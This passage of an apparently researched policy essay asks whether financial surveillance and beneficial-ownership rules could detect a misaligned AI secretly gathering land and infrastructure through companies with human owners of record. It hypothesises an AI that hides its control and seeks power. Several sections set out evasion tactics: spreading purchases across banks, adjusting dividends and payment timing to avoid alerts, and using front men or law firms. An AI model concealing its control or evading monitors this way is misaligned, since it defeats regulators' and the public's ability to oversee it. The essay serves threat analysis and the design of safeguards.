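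By the spring of 1965, people in Orlando knew that someone was buying huge amounts of land, and many guessed it was a car or aircraft manufacturer. In October, Emily Bavar, a reporter for the *Orlando Sentinel*, visited Disneyland on a press trip and asked Disney whether he was the buyer. He wouldn't admit it, but he knew so much about central Florida that she concluded he was. The paper named him on October 24, and Florida's governor confirmed it the next day. Prices nearby reportedly jumped to about $1,000 an acre, but Disney already had nearly all the land he wanted.

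The company then asked the state for the power to govern its land. In a promotional film for the project, Walt Disney described a city of 20,000 people called EPCOT, where companies would try out new technology. He died in December 1966. The following May the legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District, which could levy taxes, issue bonds, write its own building codes and build an airport or a nuclear power plant. Landowners elected its five supervisors, with one vote per acre, so the company in effect chose all five.

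The company never built the city. EPCOT opened in 1982 as a theme park, but the district kept the powers that legislators had granted it for a city. This could have happened without anyone lying, since plans change when founders die. But it is a worrying precedent for anyone who would rely on an AI's stated reasons for wanting land.

In 2022, after Disney criticized a state law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, the Florida legislature voted to dissolve the district. But the district owed about $1 billion, and local taxpayers might have had to take over the debt. In February 2023 the legislature instead kept the district and let the governor appoint its board, which gave the state back control. The debt didn't stop the state from acting, but it ruled out the simplest response, an effect like that of the rising cost of punishment in Thompson's model.

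Just before the change, the outgoing board signed an agreement that would have left its successors with little power over Disney's development for 30 years. The governor's new board and the legislature declared the agreement void, and lawsuits followed. Disney accepted that it was void in a settlement in March 2024. Three months later, Disney and the new board signed a new 15-year agreement that allows the company to expand its resort.

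The public authority was reversible, because the legislature had created the district by statute and needed only another statute to replace its board. But it didn't do this until 56 years later, and it acted because of a political quarrel rather than any new concern about a company governing itself. Disney still owns the land. To take it back, Florida would have to show a public purpose and pay what the land is worth today.

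### A data center near Tucson

Data center developers now often work through companies with other names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted three to two to sell 290 acres near Tucson to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data center complex called Project Blue. Beale dealt with the county and the local electric utility through companies named after Humphreys Peak. The public knew about Beale, but confidentiality agreements prevented county officials from naming the technology company expected to use the site.

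In July the news site *Arizona Luminaria* identified the undisclosed company behind the project as Amazon Web Services, using a county document from 2023. In August Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given the project city water. Residents objected mainly to the project's demand for water and electricity, so the council might have voted the same way without knowing about Amazon. Beale switched to air cooling for the computers, and in December Arizona's utility regulators approved a contract to supply the project with electricity.

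County officials could not find out who was behind Flannery, but some officials in Pima County knew about Amazon and had promised not to tell. A company run by an AI could ask for the same promise. Officials could then learn that an AI was in control and be unable to warn residents.

### What discovery changed

| | Flannery | Disney | Project Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until discovery | About five years | About a year and a half | About two years after the county document |
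| Who made the name public | *New York Times* | *Orlando Sentinel* | *Arizona Luminaria* |
| Law requiring the buyer to tell the public who was behind it | None | None | None |
| What changed afterward | It kept its land but has not been able to build a city | It paid more for any remaining land but got its own district | It lost access to city water but went ahead |

Each time, journalists revealed who was behind the purchases. The sellers had been paid and had little reason to investigate, and the federal agencies that looked into Flannery were concerned with foreign ownership. A register of beneficial owners, which some governments keep, might have shortened the search for Flannery's backers if officials or reporters could have consulted it.

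Discovery never undid a purchase, but it mattered when the buyer still needed something from the public, such as Solano County's votes or Tucson's water. This is a reason to want earlier discovery even if the deals are lawful, because residents can bargain better before the buyer has everything it needs.

These cases probably make discovery look easier than it is. The table can't include buyers who were never discovered. All three buyers also planned large, visible projects and would have had to identify themselves eventually. An AI that bought existing businesses through dozens of unrelated companies would leave reporters far fewer clues than Flannery, which used the same name on many deeds.

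An even bigger difference is that each of these buyers was a group of people whom reporters could identify. Once reporters had found Sramek or Disney, they could ask him what he wanted, and voters and officials could decide whether to trust him. A reporter who investigated the logistics company would quickly find its founders, who would confirm that they own it and sincerely say that the land is an investment. The reporter would then have no obvious reason to keep looking.

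## Would financial surveillance notice an AI that breaks no law?

The reporters who identified Disney and Flannery's backers had only deeds, documents and hints to work from. Banks know much more about their customers, and must by law look for suspicious payments and report them. Nearly everything the logistics agent buys involves a bank transfer, so its payments pass through this anti-money-laundering system. But the system exists to find money that comes from crime, and the agent earns its money by hauling freight.

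### From the payment to the investigator

Suppose one of the agent's companies pays $20 million for the substation. Since the company opened its account, the bank has kept a profile listing the company's owners, identified through KYC checks, and the payments to expect. A freight company normally receives money from shippers and pays truckers and fuel suppliers.

Software compares each payment with the customer's profile and with a set of rules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rule, which raises an alert when a customer pays more than a set number of new recipients within a set number of days. Many banks also use models that learn from past cases. A $20 million transfer from a company that usually pays a few thousand dollars at a time would probably raise an alert under either method, but many harmless payments also raise alerts.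 *BlazingAML* (Talati, 2026) notes that rule-based systems produce too many false alerts and still miss laundering schemes with several stages.

A bank employee then reviews the alert and may ask the company to explain the payment. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction and the source of the money.

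If the employee is still suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), usually within 30 days, and is not allowed to tell the customer. American banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* describes FinCEN as the country's financial intelligence unit, which means it collects such reports and shares them with investigators at home and abroad. Investigators at 464 agencies can also search its database directly.

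The main US thresholds come from eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* and EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026):

| Duty | Threshold | Does it apply to the substation? |
|---|---|---|
| File a currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash | No, the company pays by transfer |
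| File a SAR (banks) | $5,000, if the transaction is suspicious | Only if the bank finds it suspicious |
| Keep a record of a transfer and pass the sender's details to the next bank | $3,000 | Yes, but the record stays with the banks |

Some money services businesses near the Mexican border must also report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Elsewhere the thresholds may soon rise. The House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1799* would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer.

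A higher cash threshold would not affect the agent, which has no use for cash. A rule that favors long-standing customers might help it, because by its eighth year the logistics company would be one, with a clean record.

### Money laundering requires a crime

The U.S. Code's *Laundering of monetary instruments* forbids certain transactions that involve "the proceeds of specified unlawful activity". Several hundred crimes count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026), and a prosecutor must show that the money came from one of them. Courts accept unusual secrecy, or the use of other people to hide the real owner, as evidence of intent to conceal criminal money, but hiding lawful earnings behind several companies isn't laundering.

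Money that crosses the US border is an exception. Sending it is a crime, even if the money is clean, when the sender intends it to promote one of the listed offenses. Having earned its freight profits lawfully would therefore not protect an AI that sent them abroad to pay for a terrorist attack. But the authorities would need evidence of the plan and a person to charge.

Under the SAR rule, a bank may have to report a transaction even if it can't identify a crime. A transaction can be suspicious because it has no apparent lawful purpose, or because it is unusual for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. This part of the rule is the most likely to apply to an AI that earns its money honestly, but how it would work depends on what the bank has been told.

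In the open case, the bank knows that an AI runs the company and invests its profits in land and infrastructure. Buying a substation then fits the customer's profile, so disclosing these facts might lead to fewer alerts than withholding them. A bank could refuse customers run by AI or watch them more closely, but the money laundering statute gives it no particular reason to do either.

In the undisclosed case, the first farm purchase probably raises an alert, since freight companies rarely buy farms. The bank calls the founders, who say, and believe, that the company is investing its profits in land. The bank can also see that the money came from shippers. By the fifth purchase, buying land is normal for this customer. If the agent instead sets up a separate property company for each purchase, the bank will expect each company to buy property from the start.

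The falsified case gives the bank much more to act on. The SAR rule also covers transactions designed to evade the reporting and identification rules, so posing as a company's owner could justify a report wherever the money came from. The lie may also be the missing crime, since wire fraud is on the list of offenses. The Congressional Research Service notes that criminal proceeds can include lawfully earned money that someone keeps by committing a listed crime. A lie that costs the bank nothing may not be wire fraud, though, because that offense concerns schemes to obtain money or property. A lie told to get a loan would be easier to prosecute. But the bank has to discover the lie first, and the payments look the same as in the undisclosed case.

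A bank may also file a report just to be safe. The law protects it from being sued over a report, whereas FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025 for violations of the reporting laws. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites a British review which found that financial institutions often report mainly to show that they comply. So a bank might well file a SAR about the logistics company, even though the company has done nothing illegal. What happens to that SAR depends on how investigators use the millions of others.

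### How much crime does the system find?

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Nobody publishes the share of SARs that investigators use, but about 20,000 of that year's SARs, or 0.4%, named people under investigation in five FBI programs. This percentage understates use because it leaves out every other agency and reports that become useful years later.

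In a 2018 survey of 19 institutions, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs at the median institution. The institute has an interest in a low figure, because its members pay for the reporting system and would like it to cost less. Investigators can also read a report in the database without contacting the bank that filed it, so the banks don't know about every use.

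Of the investigations that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025, 88.6% concerned a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7% began with a filing. In the rest, investigators had some other reason to start, and may have looked up the filings afterward. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes their chief, Guy Ficco, as saying the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". However, the 11.7% figure is more relevant to an AI that nobody suspects yet.

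FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 90% said that the data helped them find new leads. That suggests the reports are useful to people who search them, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey shows.

Critics mostly object to the volume of reports. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that most are filed only because someone handled more than $10,000 in cash, and that nobody has published data showing this threshold is a good way to catch criminals. In a letter summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year and complained that enforcement rewards following procedure more than getting results.

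Another measure of the system is how much criminal money authorities recover. Europol, the EU's police agency, compared the amounts that member states reported seizing between 2010 and 2014 with an estimate that illegal markets in the EU earn about €110 billion a year. It found that authorities froze 2.2% of the proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime made a similar comparison worldwide, using a review of earlier estimates of criminal income, and concluded that authorities probably seized about 0.2% of the money laundered.

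Both estimates divide a known number by a very uncertain one. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN's figure that criminals launder 2 to 5% of the world's GDP each year, or $800 billion to $2 trillion. The recovered share could therefore easily be more than twice as high as estimated, but it would still be small.

Defenders of the system answer that recovered money is the wrong measure because it leaves out deterrence. Some people may never commit a fraud because they couldn't spend the proceeds, and those who do have to pay launderers or keep their money in forms that are hard to use. This is plausible, but crimes that didn't happen are very hard to measure. Goldar and colleagues cite a 2024 US Government Accountability Office report that found the overall impact of American reporting hard to assess.

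The threat of detection may deter an AI from earning money dishonestly or lying to banks, but it does little to stop one that already accumulates money lawfully and tells banks the truth.

### One correct alert in 1,100

Suppose the authorities decided to look for AI-controlled companies anyway and built a detector for the purpose. Of 10 million companies, a misaligned AI controls 100. The detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged company really is one of the 100 is

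$$\frac{0.9\times100}{0.9\times100+0.01\times9{,}999{,}900}=\frac{90}{100{,}089}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}112}$$

The detector flags 90 of the companies it is meant to find. It also flags about 100,000 ordinary ones, because its 1% error rate applies to nearly 10 million companies. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only nine ordinary companies in every million.

Detecting ordinary money laundering poses the same problem, though less severely. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) studies transactions of which about one in 1,000 is laundering, and warns that a model with an excellent score on a common test can still produce more false alarms than anyone could handle. If one in 1,000 companies were AI-controlled, rather than the one in 100,000 in the example, the detector above would be right about once in 12 alerts.

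The Rwandan study assumes that each alert takes an analyst an hour. At that rate, about 50 people could check all 100,089 alerts in a year, which a government could easily afford. An hour might be enough for a company that turns out to have no humans in charge. At the logistics company, however, the founders' honest answers would reveal nothing unusual. To find out who really makes the decisions, an analyst might need to read years of messages between the founders and the agent. If that took a month per company, checking them all in a year would take more than 8,000 people, and the analysts would need a legal basis for demanding the messages.

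The example is too pessimistic in treating the 100 companies as unrelated, because a single AI might control all of them. An investigator who confirmed that an AI controlled one could trace the others through its payments, lawyers and lenders, so the authorities wouldn't have to find 90 separately.

### Does machine learning improve the odds?

Machine learning has made ordinary monitoring more accurate. Zhang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC built a model to find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each week it scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100. The model raised the share of correct alerts from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89%, and the number of alerts from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 a month to about 269.

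These figures come from a live system, which makes them unusually good evidence, but they don't show how many mules the model missed. The bank's training data also included 1,680 customers whom the police or its own investigators had identified as mules, and nobody has a comparable set of companies known to be controlled by a misaligned AI.

Much research now focuses on networks of payments instead of single accounts. Shahbazi and colleagues trained a model on about five million transactions, of which 0.1% were laundering. The model treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, so it can detect money that spreads out to many accounts or travels in a circle. They measured the share of alerts that were correct, averaged over settings that catch more and more of the laundering. Their model scored 65%, and a standard method that used the same information about accounts and payments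 scored 38%. A larger network model without their improvements scored 34%, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

The data was synthetic, and a model may do worse with real customers, who don't follow a script. A more basic problem is that launderers send money in circles to hide where it came from, whereas a lawful buyer like the logistics agent has no need to do this and can pay the farmer directly from the freight account.

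Goldar and colleagues used real data from a Norwegian insurer, which included 148 claims that the insurer had refused and reported as suspected laundering and about 2.5 million ordinary claims. Their best model caught nearly two-thirds of the reported claims while selecting between 2% and 6% of all claims for review. If those rates held for the whole collection, reviewing 4% would mean checking about 100,000 claims to find just under 100 of the reported ones. That is roughly one in 1,000, close to the odds in the example, and Goldar and colleagues reasonably consider this model useful. They also note that such models usually learn to predict which customers a company will report, and few of those reports lead to a conviction.

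Models can also sort the alerts that older rules produce. Shahbazi and colleagues cite one that removed a third of the false alerts and kept 98.8% of the correct ones. In a test at the Norwegian bank DNB, described in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), machine learning cut manual reviews by 51% and still found 80% of the suspicious cases. Savings like these matter to a bank, but they barely change the example:

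| Detector | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| With a third of false alerts removed | 89 | 67,000 | 750 |
| With a second, independent test of equal accuracy | 81 | 1,000 | 13 |

A second test helps far more if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but this is hard to arrange. For example, if one test flags companies that grow fast and the other flags companies that never pay a dividend, both will wrongly flag many of the same young companies.

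*Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) describes a way to hold the rate of false alerts to a level chosen in advance. This would keep analysts from being overwhelmed, but if AI-controlled companies resemble ordinary ones, a detector with a strict limit on false alerts will flag hardly any of them.

Some methods look for unusual customers and need no confirmed cases. They could find an AI-run company that behaves strangely, along with many strange companies run by people. Andon Labs has let AI agents run shops and online businesses. These could provide some examples of how AI-run companies use a bank account, though as far as anyone knows, those agents had no hidden goal.

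### What might give an AI away

An AI that wants to accumulate wealth has no family to support and doesn't need time off, so its companies might reinvest all their profit, pay their owners nothing and stay active at all hours. Each of these practices is also common among ordinary companies.

The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that only about a fifth of listed American companies outside finance and utilities paid a dividend in 1999. Berkshire Hathaway has paid one dividend under Warren Buffett, in 1967. Paying no wages is also common. About 30 million American businesses have no employees, although most are self-employed people who take the profits. Official statistics don't show how many companies are active around the clock, but any online shop with automatic payments could look that way to a bank.

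Fast growth is rarer. In rich countries, a few percent of firms with at least ten employees typically grow by more than 20% a year for three years. The United States has about 1.3 million firms of that size, so if 3% of them grow that fast, that is roughly 40,000 firms.

Looking for all of these features together would narrow the search. Suppose half of the 40,000 ordinary firms reinvest everything and a quarter of those are active at all hours. Both fractions are guesses, but they would leave 5,000 ordinary firms. If all 100 AI-controlled companies showed the same combination, investigators would find about one for every 51 flagged companies they checked, which is manageable.

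But the companies probably wouldn't all show this pattern. The logistics company pays its founders a dividend and hires truckers, and a company that only holds farmland may have no staff and little activity. An AI that knew what banks were looking for could also change its behavior cheaply. If the AI in the earlier growth example paid out enough each year to grow by 23% instead of 25%, it would reach 1% of the world's wealth in 40 years instead of 36. It could also make its payments during office hours at almost no cost.

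An AI's purchases may be harder to disguise. If it needed substations and data centers enough to accept a poor return on them, it couldn't stop buying them without giving up part of its goal. But a human investor who expects demand for data centers to rise would want the same properties. To tell that the AI had overpaid, an analyst would also have to know what it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

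The agent may also use a different bank for each company, so that no bank sees more than one or two purchases. US law lets banks share information about customers, but the purpose of this sharing is to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information, and about 65,000 SARs mentioned such sharing in 2025, or 1.4% of the total. FinCEN can also ask banks across the country to search for a person's accounts, but only if investigators reasonably suspect that person of money laundering or terrorism.

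Congress could let banks share information about any group of companies that is buying up infrastructure, whether or not they suspect a crime. That would give analysts a better chance of connecting the agent's purchases. It would also expose the affairs of every family or investment fund that lawfully buys land through several companies, and these far outnumber such agents.

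## Can ownership rules reveal an AI behind a company?

If the agent's payments look like any other company's, investigators can try to find out who controls the company. Many governments require companies to name their beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control them. These rules are meant to expose people who hide behind companies, but people often get around them. An AI can also control a company, but it is not a natural person, so the company cannot name it as a beneficial owner.

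### Tracing an owner through three companies

Suppose a company called Cedar owns the substation. Birch owns 60% of Cedar, Alder owns 60% of Birch, and a woman named Maria owns 60% of Alder. Many small investors own the rest of each company.

An investigator starts with Cedar's registration. If the place where Cedar is registered keeps a list of shareholders, the investigator finds Birch on it, then requests Birch's shareholder list from the authorities that registered Birch, and so on up the chain. Each step may require a formal request to another country. As LoPucki points out, the search can end at any company whose government doesn't collect the names of owners.

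When LoPucki wrote, a Delaware corporation had to give the state a business address, the name of whoever filed its papers and the name of an agent to receive legal documents. Neither the filer nor the agent had to know who owned it. LoPucki completed an annual report for a Delaware corporation that had no directors, and the state continued to list it as in good standing. A buyer could also get a ready-made "shelf company" from a seller who had no duty to record the sale.

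If the investigator does reach Maria, the next step is to decide whether she counts as Cedar's beneficial owner. Most rules count anyone who owns about 25% of a company or who controls it by other means. Multiplying the stakes gives her share of Cedar:

$$0.6\times0.6\times0.6=0.216$$

Maria's 21.6% share of Cedar is below the 25% threshold, but she still controls the company. She can outvote everyone else in Alder, so she decides how Alder votes in Birch, and therefore how Birch votes in Cedar. British law deals with this by following majority stakes up the chain and crediting her with Birch's entire 60% stake in Cedar.

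The test of control by other means also covers people who own nothing. LoPucki mentions shareholders who follow someone else's instructions out of loyalty or fear, or because both gain from it. He also describes an investor who buys a derivative, a contract whose value follows the price of Cedar's shares. The dealer that sells it usually buys the shares to protect itself. If the dealer then votes them as the investor wishes, the investor may control Cedar without owning any shares. LoPucki concludes that beneficial ownership is hard to discover and even harder to prove.

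### A form with no place for an AI

All of these examples have a human at the end of the chain, and the FATF standard assumes there always is one. LoPucki quotes an explanation of the standard that a company can never be the ultimate controller because a natural person always controls it. If an AI makes Alder's decisions, this is no longer true.

If a bank can't find anyone who owns or controls a corporate customer, FATF says it should identify the company's senior managing official instead. This makes sense for a company with thousands of small shareholders, since the chief executive probably runs it. But if an AI runs the company, the bank would record the name of a human whom most readers would take to be the controller. Like FATF, FinCEN assumed there would always be a person to name. It told American companies that it expected each of them to have at least one beneficial owner to report.

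In the undisclosed case, the logistics company's founders could enter their own names on the form, and the filing would be complete and accurate. Anyone who read it would conclude that the founders choose what the company buys.

A company without members, of the kind Bayern describes, would find it harder to comply because it may have no human to name as its owner. In Britain it could state that it knows of nobody who qualifies. That would be close to honest, and it would not make the company stand out, because hundreds of thousands of British companies have said the same, for example because no shareholder owns more than a quarter. In most other places the company would have to leave the owner's name blank, name a hired manager or lie.

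A government could add a question about AI control, but it would have to define control. That is harder than counting shares, because many companies already let software set prices and reorder stock. The logistics company's founders could also truthfully say that they approved the agent's mandate.

### The choice between admitting and lying

LoPucki thinks requiring companies to name their beneficial owners is probably the best way to detect those controlled by algorithms. Such a company would have to admit that an algorithm controls it or falsely name a human. Investigators could then question anyone named who didn't seem a plausible controller. He cites *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 World Bank study of how corrupt officials hide money, which found that front men usually confess and cooperate once the police pursue them.

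The study doesn't extend this finding to professionals who set up and run companies for clients. An AI with money could hire a law firm rather than a stranger, and almost all the investigators interviewed for the study mentioned lawyer-client confidentiality as an obstacle.

The police also need a reason to question a particular front man. Suppose 100 of a country's 10 million companies have no human behind them, and each names a front man. If investigators picked 10,000 companies at random and questioned their owners, they would expect to find

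$$100\times\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.1$$

of the 100, so they would probably find none. A register helps by giving them somewhere better to start. A retired schoolteacher listed as the owner of four substations would stand out, and the AI would have to pay more for a front man with a career in the power industry.

A front man who confesses may not know much. If the agent hired him by email under a human name, he can tell the police only that he has never met his employer. But the police would know that the filing was false and could trace the emails and payments.

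LoPucki's argument works best when a company lies about who owns it. It leaves out a third possibility, that the company names real owners who don't make the decisions. The logistics company's founders have no false ownership claim to admit, but investigators could still ask them when they last rejected one of the agent's purchases.

### Four changes to the law

LoPucki thought that governments would need to make essentially four changes to prevent or control such companies:

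1. Regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers have installed them.
2. Prohibit algorithms from controlling companies.
3. Require all companies to reveal their beneficial owners.
4. Automate international cooperation so that authorities can trace money across borders in real time, which would require changes to treaties.

LoPucki doubted that these reforms would come in time. Anonymous companies are a major industry, and ending anonymity would expose bribery and money laundering as well as companies run by algorithms. A state that acted alone would mostly lose customers to other states. Limits on how developers program AI would also face opposition, because they could weaken a country's weapons or slow its research. And if AI-run companies were already rich when the debate took place, they could lawfully spend money to influence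 it without revealing that an AI ran them. LoPucki concluded that the law probably can't be fixed once such companies become powerful.

He was at first too pessimistic about the third change. He said it was not "presently viable" and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill to require disclosure had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a similar law less than three years after his article.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

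The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, and companies had to start reporting their beneficial owners in 2024. Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026) explains that a beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. The rule covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

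The Corporate Transparency Act's ownership reporting requirement was in full effect for less than a year. In December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked it nationwide, and a second nationwide order followed in January. By February 18, 2025, higher courts and the second judge had put both orders on hold, but on March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens and companies. Later that month FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, but they could leave out their American owners.

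The exemption became permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change a victory for common sense and small businesses in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN also announced that it would delete the ownership information it already held on Americans. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains that FinCEN will identify these records by details such as a US passport or driver's license, and will post a notice when it has finished deleting them.

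The Treasury's main reason was cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) repeats an estimate that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in labor in the first year, or roughly $680 per company. After that, new reports and updates would cost about $5.6 billion a year. Most of the companies are small businesses that have done nothing wrong. The Treasury also argued that foreign companies pose greater risks, and that banks would still have to ask any company opening an account about its owners.

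The same document concedes that the exemption could make it easier to hide criminal money, and that in 2022 the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness. FinCEN had not yet been able to robustly quantify the information's value to investigators. The Treasury therefore compared a detailed cost estimate with a largely unmeasured benefit. The law's supporters also can't show that the benefit exceeded $21.7 billion.

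In October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the rule. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), they argue that Congress didn't allow the Treasury to exempt 99.9% of the businesses the law was meant to cover, and that the records due for deletion might contain evidence of unsolved crimes. They have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting records.

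Delaware is one of the states suing, although LoPucki described it as the state most resistant to collecting this information. Delaware may support a federal rule because it applies in every state, so Delaware wouldn't lose customers to Nevada.

Other critics pointed out that a foreigner can avoid reporting by forming an American company. Haynes Boone reports that FinCEN left this gap open and relied on banks' checks and existing law enforcement tools. But *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use FinCEN's ownership database for those checks.

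The original rule might not have covered the logistics company. It exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and more than $5 million in revenue, along with their wholly owned subsidiaries. If the agent had instead set up separate companies under the founders' names, each would have had to report. An investigator who searched for the founders could then have seen the farmland, the substation and the data center together, even though each company used a different bank. Connecting holdings in this way would have been the register's main use in the undisclosed case, but the exemption would have prevented it if the logistics company qualified. The database was also confidential, so it would not have helped reporters such as those who identified Flannery's backers.

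In the falsified case, the exemption also removes a possible offense. The stranger who posed as an owner now has to lie only to the bank. Under the original rule, he would also have had to lie to FinCEN, and a deliberate lie to FinCEN carried up to two years in prison.

The Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to the Act, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The Act is still law, so a later administration could restore the reporting duty with a new rule. But if FinCEN deletes the records first, companies that had already filed would have to file again.

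### Registers in Britain and the European Union

Since 2016, nearly all British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" in a register that anyone can search for free. These are people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the directors, or otherwise have significant influence or control.

For years Companies House, which runs the register, published what companies sent it with hardly any checks. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Most of these were presumably typing errors, but checks too weak to catch them would also miss a plausible front man. Outsiders could find the errors only because the register is public, and they could not make a similar count in FinCEN's database because it is confidential.

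In 2024, Companies House gained the power to question and reject filings. Since November 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identity, and the government gave existing ones a year to begin complying. This should remove infants from the register and make invented people harder to register. But verification only confirms that the named person exists, so a front man who used his own passport would pass.

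A second British register covers land. Since August 2022, a foreign company has had to register and name its beneficial owners before it can become the legal owner of British property. Companies that already owned property had until January 2023 to do so, though the rule didn't apply to the oldest purchases. The rule depends on where the land is, so an AI could not avoid it by forming its company in a place with weaker rules.

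The register has large gaps, though. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani et al., 2023) studied 152,000 properties that foreign companies owned in England and Wales. For 71% of them, the public could not find essential information about the beneficial owners. Most of these gaps came from how Parliament had written the law, not from companies breaking it, so better enforcement alone would not have closed many of them. For example, the register kept information about trusts from the public, and a company that held land on someone else's behalf had to name its own owners but not that other person. The government has since let people apply to see some of the information on trusts.

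In 2018 the European Union required its members to open their registers of beneficial owners to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement in November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days.

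A 2024 directive restores access for people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaign groups whose work is connected with fighting money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put this part into national law. The condition is reasonable for reporters tracing stolen money, but it might exclude one who only wants to know who is lawfully buying up a valley, since there may be no crime to investigate.

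From July 2027, EU rules will also require foreign companies that have bought real estate in the EU since 2014 to register their beneficial owners. The European Commission will be able to propose thresholds below 25% for riskier types of company. A lower threshold would reveal more human shareholders but not an AI that owns no shares.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
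| Who must report | About 20,000 foreign companies | Nearly all British companies, and foreign companies that own land | Companies in every member state |
| Ownership test | At least 25% | More than 25% | More than 25%, becoming 25% or more in July 2027 |
| Who can see the register | Mainly the authorities | Anyone, with some exceptions | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
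| What the logistics company would report | Nothing | Its founders | Its founders |

### The American real estate rule

FinCEN has also tried to collect ownership information when a company buys property. In 2016 it began ordering title insurers in certain cities to report companies that bought expensive homes without a loan. In 2024 it adopted a nationwide rule with no minimum price. Whoever handled the sale would have to report nearly every transfer of a home to a company or trust if no regulated lender had financed it. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year.

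The rule took effect on March 1, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. On March 19, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas struck it down in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026). The law lets FinCEN demand reports of "any suspicious transaction", and FinCEN had argued that buying a home without a loan through a company was suspicious as a category. The judge answered that if a type of purchase became suspicious because some criminals used it, nearly every type of transaction would be suspicious.

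FinCEN's best evidence was that about 42% of the purchases reported under its earlier orders involved people or companies that also appeared in a suspicious activity report. The judge was unconvinced, partly because those orders covered only selected places and prices, and partly because banks may file such reports out of caution. The evidence that banks file defensively supports his second point. But 42% is high even for a system that produces millions of reports a year, which suggests that these purchases were at least worth examining.

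A federal court in Florida had upheld the same rule a month earlier. *What Is Going on with FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?* (Granwell and Titens, 2026) counts four federal lawsuits over the rule. The government appealed the Texas decision in May, and FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that nobody has to file while that decision stands. If FinCEN wins, it will not ask for reports on sales made in the meantime.

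The rule covers homes, so even if it returns, it will do little about the logistics agent, which buys farmland, a substation and a data center. The Texas decision would also make it hard for FinCEN to extend the rule to such property, since buying a farm through a company is no more suspicious in itself than buying a house that way. Congress could require reports on purchases of land and power infrastructure whether or not they look suspicious, but the reports would still name the founders unless Congress also required buyers to disclose who or what makes their decisions.

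## Would identity checks stop an AI from opening accounts and companies?

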